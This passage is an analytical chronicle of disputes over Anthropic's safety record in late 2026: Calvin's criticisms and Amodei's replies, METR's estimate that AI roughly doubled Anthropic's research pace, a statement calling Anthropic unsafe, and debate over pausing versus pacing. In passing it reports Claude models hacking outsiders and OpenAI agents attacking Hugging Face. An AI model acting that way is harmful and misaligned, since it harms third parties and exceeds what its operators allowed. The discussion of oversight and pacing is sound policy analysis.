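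The five checks give good reason to think that critics obtained the promise to revise the wording on state laws. The promise came within days, it addressed their complaint, and Cimino acknowledged them. The concession was small, however, because he offered no new text. Anthropic had kept the draft confidential, so it is doubtful that it would have offered even this much without the leak. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive.

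### Calvin's nine criticisms

On 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported. He went beyond the bill and listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied early on 21 October in a post that had more than 800,000 views by that afternoon. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and sorts the answers:

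| What Calvin criticised | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business that predated his September call to slow down |
| 2. It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | The same |
| 4. Anthropic spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
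| 5. Version 3.0 of its scaling policy dropped the promise to stop alone | Defended the change as necessary for flexibility |
| 6. It was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on models used internally | Defended this as necessary for flexibility |
| 7. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked this back | Could have been handled better |
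| 8. It commented after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| 9. It circulated the draft bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last three. Mowshowitz had the impression that Amodei still regarded them as mistakes any company will sometimes make, since a company shouldn't aim for zero errors. The letter to Congress was a serious one. In an assessment of the hacking incidents published in September, Anthropic itself judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned.

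He disagreed more fundamentally with the rest of the list. He wrote that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the "race to the top", Anthropic's long-standing strategy of building AI responsibly so that other companies feel pressure to do the same. He thought the strategy worked far better for a company at the frontier. On this view, chips and computing power are part of the safety plan, because without them Anthropic would fall behind and lose its influence.

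There is some evidence for this. Altman promised to copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's essay, though the attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI a strong reason to want them. But the argument can justify almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead. Amodei later qualified it in a footnote to his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. That is hard to reconcile with the comment about second place.

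### Nine decisions offered in return

Amodei then gave a list of his own. He argued that in the past year Anthropic had made nine decisions that helped safety and hurt it commercially, and that these far outweighed Calvin's examples:

| Decision | Why it was costly, or might have been |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | AI regulation was unpopular, and Amodei considered the support politically dangerous for the company |
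| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Biologists joke about them, and competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic |
| Holding back its Mythos-class models from February to June | Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | It promoted rules that would bind Anthropic too |
| Its clash with the Department of War | The department was a customer |
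| Supporting export controls on AI chips | Chip makers and the companies that buy from them oppose the controls |
| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Lost revenue |
| Publishing long reports on its models and their risks | They take work and give critics evidence to use |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock could be worth a great deal |

The delay to Mythos is the strongest example. Customers wanted the product, but for four months Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence while it built stronger safeguards. The export controls are weaker evidence, since they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz agreed that the decisions had been expensive and didn't think any of them was a scheme, but he believed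 that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

The first item is in tension with the last of Calvin's criticisms. Amodei said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Yet the draft bill would have overridden SB 53, and critics thought the rules replacing it were too weak. A company can reasonably prefer one national law to several state ones, but it can't count its support for a state law as a lasting sacrifice while asking Congress to override that law.

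### What Amodei left unanswered

Calvin's third and fourth criticisms raised the hardest question. In September Amodei had named AI's growing role in building its own successors as a main reason to slow down, yet Calvin pointed out that Anthropic was spending heavily to increase that role. Anthropic could answer that the spending began before September. That would explain why it started, but would leave open whether it would now spend less. Computing deals last for years, so an agreement made before the essay will keep providing capacity long after it.

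The defence of flexibility also did not answer Calvin's objection, which was to the flexibility itself. SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes. If Anthropic puts fewer promises in the document it uses to comply with the law, the state has less to enforce, however demanding the company's other policies are. Amodei may be right that binding rules would force the company into bad decisions when circumstances change, but without such rules outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement, and the draft bill had just given them a reason to doubt it.

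Amodei's November essay partly answered the question about research. It proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training as well as dangerous releases. The legislation's five principles included embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The proposal was much stronger than the leaked draft. Critics can claim part of the credit, since they had complained loudly that the draft was too weak, but Cimino had already said that Anthropic was trying to turn the ideas about pacing into policy. Amodei also linked to his reply to Calvin as evidence that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

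### The same critic, a year apart

Amodei began his reply by thanking Calvin. He called himself "a fan" of Calvin's investigative work and said the comments came from "a constructive, honest place". He added that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. In October 2025, OpenAI's Jason Kwon responded to Calvin by questioning Encode's funding and its possible links to Elon Musk.

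The two companies were answering different complaints. Calvin accused OpenAI of using a lawsuit to intimidate his organisation, and Kwon was defending a legal tactic while the case was still under way. Both Kwon and Amodei gave reasons, but Kwon treated Calvin's motives as part of the dispute and conceded no mistakes. Amodei accepted that Calvin was sincere, argued about what Anthropic had done, and conceded three mistakes.

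Anthropic also had more to gain from courtesy. It had filed for its share sale by 27 October, and Amodei says many employees join because of its reputation for responsible behaviour. A quarrel with a respected safety advocate would have damaged that reputation. Amodei gave up little by being civil, and he conceded nothing on the computing deals or the research spending. But Calvin did get detailed answers that he and others could check, and he did not have to pay a lawyer.

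## The statement against Anthropic and the refusal to pause (November and December 2026)

In October Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic was spending heavily on automating AI research while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. On 5 November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Two weeks later, people who agree on little else about AI signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". At the end of the month Amodei published an essay in which he proposed legal limits on the pace of AI but again refused a pause.

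### How METR measured Anthropic's speed

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or it may tune its models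 to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

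Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment. They also gave METR's main caveat, that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade and messier work may not have sped up as much. Most of the progress METR measured came before Amodei's September call to slow down, so the estimate does not show that he ignored his own advice. By METR's estimate, Anthropic would have to halve its pace to return to that of 2025.

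In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was probably lower, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

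The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's scaling policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling in the pace of progress, and the company's two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that reach it. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold. Reaching the policy's threshold would not have been enough to force a delay, since both promises also depend on what competitors do. But people who had only the public version could not tell how close to that threshold the company thought it was.

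Bot Mutiny adds two details relevant to METR's independence. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, so one of Calvin's complaints went unexamined. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict. In September, Dave Karpf had predicted that badly paid evaluators would end up applying to the companies they watched.

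### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Three years earlier the same group had published the extinction statement that Amodei signed.

The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such systems or use them to concentrate power. They say the company uses its safety branding to appeal to investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". They want people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

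The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's branding before the share sale. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic warned the public about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

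METR's estimate makes it hard to deny that Anthropic was speeding towards self-improving AI, whatever its intentions. The February charge is also correct, but "quietly" is the wrong word, because Anthropic announced the change and its employees debated it with critics in public. Its lobbying record is mixed. Anthropic got SB 1047 narrowed before giving it cautious support, and its leaked draft bill would have overridden parts of three state laws. But it endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI was lobbying against it.

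The signers had very different reasons to object to the company:

| Signer | Known for |
|---|---|
| Nate Soares, president of MIRI | Wanting AI development to stop |
| Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI | Wanting a pause |
| Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project | Asking companies to publish safety policies and keep to them |
| Thomas Dietterich, former president of the main American association for AI research | Objecting to surveys that take an "AI-doomer" perspective |
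| Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of The Authors Guild | Representing writers |
| Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face | Sharing AI models openly |
| Guillaume Verdon, also known as Beff Jezos | Founding e/acc, a movement of accelerationists |

Their statement makes no specific demand of Anthropic, so it calls for neither reform nor a halt. That is probably how it attracted both Soares and Verdon. Someone who wants AI stopped can sign because Anthropic is racing, and an accelerationist can sign because the company lobbies for regulation. But Anthropic could not satisfy both, since giving up its lobbying for safety laws would please some signers and alarm others.

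In September Amodei had written that Anthropic "sought a middle way" between giving up the technology and building it recklessly. The signatures showed that people at both extremes were angry with him, but their anger would be weak evidence that he had found a middle way, as with earlier claims to the middle ground. The company also could not dismiss the whole coalition as doomers.

Some signers had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI on safety. Constantin reports that Hendrycks thought the signers were united by alarm at any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Wolf is a less obvious case, because a month earlier Anthropic had said it was in early talks with Hugging Face about outside evaluation.

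A defender of Anthropic could fairly ask why the signers singled it out, when OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had let METR in to measure its speed. In their introduction, the signers accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but say that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This is a reasonable complaint about hypocrisy, but it doesn't show which company is the most dangerous. It also gives companies a perverse incentive not to claim to be safe, since they would then escape the charge.

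Amodei's most significant public remarks in the week after the listing were about Axios' reporting on whether people should hand control to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeated slogans about human control without building their products any differently. The Center for AI Safety had made much the same accusation against him a week earlier.

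Amodei's essay of 30 November comes closer to an answer. He denied that a "race to the top" means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He described it as a way of spreading good practices, with recruitment as an example. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is close to what the signers had said.

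### Amodei's five principles

The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for frontier AI companies. Eli Lifland replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The group liked most of the outline:

| Principle | What it would involve | The AI Futures Project's view |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | In favour |
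| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, must test frontier models | In favour |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives evaluators access close to an employee's | In favour |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A much more capable model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it may help build later ones | Promising, but the wait should be longer |
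| Pacing the frontier | Models that pass set levels of ability are blocked unless safety and security have improved to match | Would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research |

Amodei's proposal was much stricter than the draft bill that leaked in October. He now wanted testers to be licensed rather than self-certified, and he wanted the government to be able to block both releases and internal training through a "well-defined administrative process". He also treated a federal law as mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go beyond it in most areas. He added that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it carelessly causes.

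In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought the federal government might reasonably override state rules on ordinary matters such as labelling AI content, but not on frontier AI.

The disagreement over pacing is partly about measurement. To block a model for being too capable and not safe enough, officials have to judge how dangerous it is. In February Anthropic had cited its own difficulty making such judgements as a reason for rewriting its scaling policy. A cap on computing power would not require that judgement, but officials would still have to decide what counts as AI research and check how companies used their computers. Lifland's group still wanted the government to be able to block models. It expected disputes over these decisions but preferred them to trusting companies to weigh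 the public's interest against their own.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by six weeks, and promised to try a 14-day version of the waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with the delay.

Lifland estimated how much time each measure would buy, using his group's forecasting model. He looked at when AI would be able to do all AI research without people, and when it could do nearly all white-collar work:

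- A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would push back full automation of AI research by about two months, and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.
- Anthropic's 14-day wait would push them back by about two weeks and four weeks, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress.
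- The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this.

The last figure is so small because Anthropic's researchers kept working while the training run was on hold. All the estimates are medians from very wide ranges and depend on the group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Even so, they suggest that the less conspicuous of Anthropic's two steps matters more.

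### The three reasons for refusing a pause

Amodei wrote that he still considered a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

#### Authoritarian states

Lifland and his colleagues also want to avoid losing to China, but they would have the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible, before negotiating, to buy time and show the Chinese government that it was serious. The United States would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without falling behind, and try to slow China down as well.

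Amodei also favours talks with China, but he wants American companies to keep building during them and Washington to maintain its restrictions on chip exports. That would give China little reason to believe that the United States wants to slow down. But if the United States paused first, China could drag out the negotiations while it caught up, and the Americans would have to recognise this in time.

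The argument over a pause also depends on the length of the American lead. Amodei argues that democracies are far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. That weakens the case against a short pause. But the AI Futures Project thinks safety will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would last, so it considers an agreement with China necessary.

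#### The benefits of AI

Amodei went into AI hoping it would speed up the search for treatments. A pause would delay those treatments, and some people would die waiting for them. Halt advocates should count those deaths against a pause.

However, this argument is about how long to wait. A temporary pause postpones the benefits, and the mildest proposals would leave existing AI systems in use. Amodei's own waiting period would also postpone the benefits, so he already accepts some delay in return for safety. How much more delay is worth accepting depends on how likely AI is to kill people or escape control if companies carry on, and therefore on his remaining reason.

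#### Whether AI can be built safely

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small".

Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and described it as a belief that good management and moderate caution will be enough. He accepted that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thought even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a race to the top leads other companies to copy precautions that won't work, while Anthropic's progress pushes them to go faster.

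The AI Futures Project doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI share human aims, even if AI does much of the safety research. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States might make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Nobody can yet test either forecast on a superintelligence. Amodei needs his to be right before companies build one. If Lifland is too pessimistic, the main harm from a pause is delay, provided that China does not use the time to get ahead.

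Amodei added in brackets that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This implies that the danger from authoritarian states is not decisive for him, since they could carry on after Anthropic stopped. His refusal to pause therefore rests mostly on his confidence that AI can be made safe. The remark also resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, but it is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on what Anthropic believes, whereas the 2023 policy named tests that would stop training.

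### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also endorsed a slower pace without promising to stop. Altman and Hassabis both backed Amodei's September essay, and Mowshowitz titled a section of his 2 December review "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

Hassabis has expressed more support for a pause than Amodei has. In January he said he thought he would advocate one if every other leading company agreed to it. Amodei may share Hassabis's doubts about whether they ever would, but he also calls a pause undesirable, and his essay gives two reasons not to stop even if all the companies were ready to.

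In September David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise they would show they were after regulatory capture. Some of Amodei's principles could favour large companies, which can more easily pay for audits and host evaluators. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it applies to significantly more capable models and so would hold back the leading company most, and because Amodei wants an agency to be able to lengthen it.

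Anthropic's delayed training run and 14-day wait partly meet Sacks's challenge, because no law required either. But Lifland estimates that the delayed run slowed the arrival of dangerous AI by less than a week.
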